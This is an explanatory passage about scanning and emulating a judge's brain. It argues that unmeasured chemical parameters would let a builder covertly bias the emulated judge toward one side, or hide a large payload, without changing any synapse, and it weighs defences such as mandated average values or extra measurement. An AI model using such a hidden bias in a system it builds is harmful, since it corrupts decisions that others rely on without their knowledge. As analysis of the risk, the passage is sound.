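A builder that wanted to influence an emulated judge could exploit these missing values. It could set the rules for releasing one of these chemicals so that she becomes slightly calmer and more trusting when the owners' lawyers speak. Every synapse would still match the scan. She would probably mistake the calm for her own response to a good argument, and her temperament in other cases would not change.

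The missing values also leave a lot of room for a hidden change. If the builder could make one free yes-or-no choice for each of 80 billion neurons, those choices could hold 10 gigabytes of information, far more than a program that checks a digital signature needs. However, turning scattered chemical settings into a working program would be extremely difficult. A simple bias in mood would need much less.

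A court could require the emulation to use published average values for each type of cell, just as it could require middle values for uncertain synapses. But this would erase whatever was unusual about the judge's own chemistry, and perhaps also her patience or her temper.

The alternative is to measure more. Technicians could label molecules as well as membranes before photographing the slices, and doctors could take blood samples and record some of her brain activity while she was alive. But a blood sample would only show her level of a stress hormone on one morning, and the builder would still have to decide how fast that level rises when a lawyer shouts at her.
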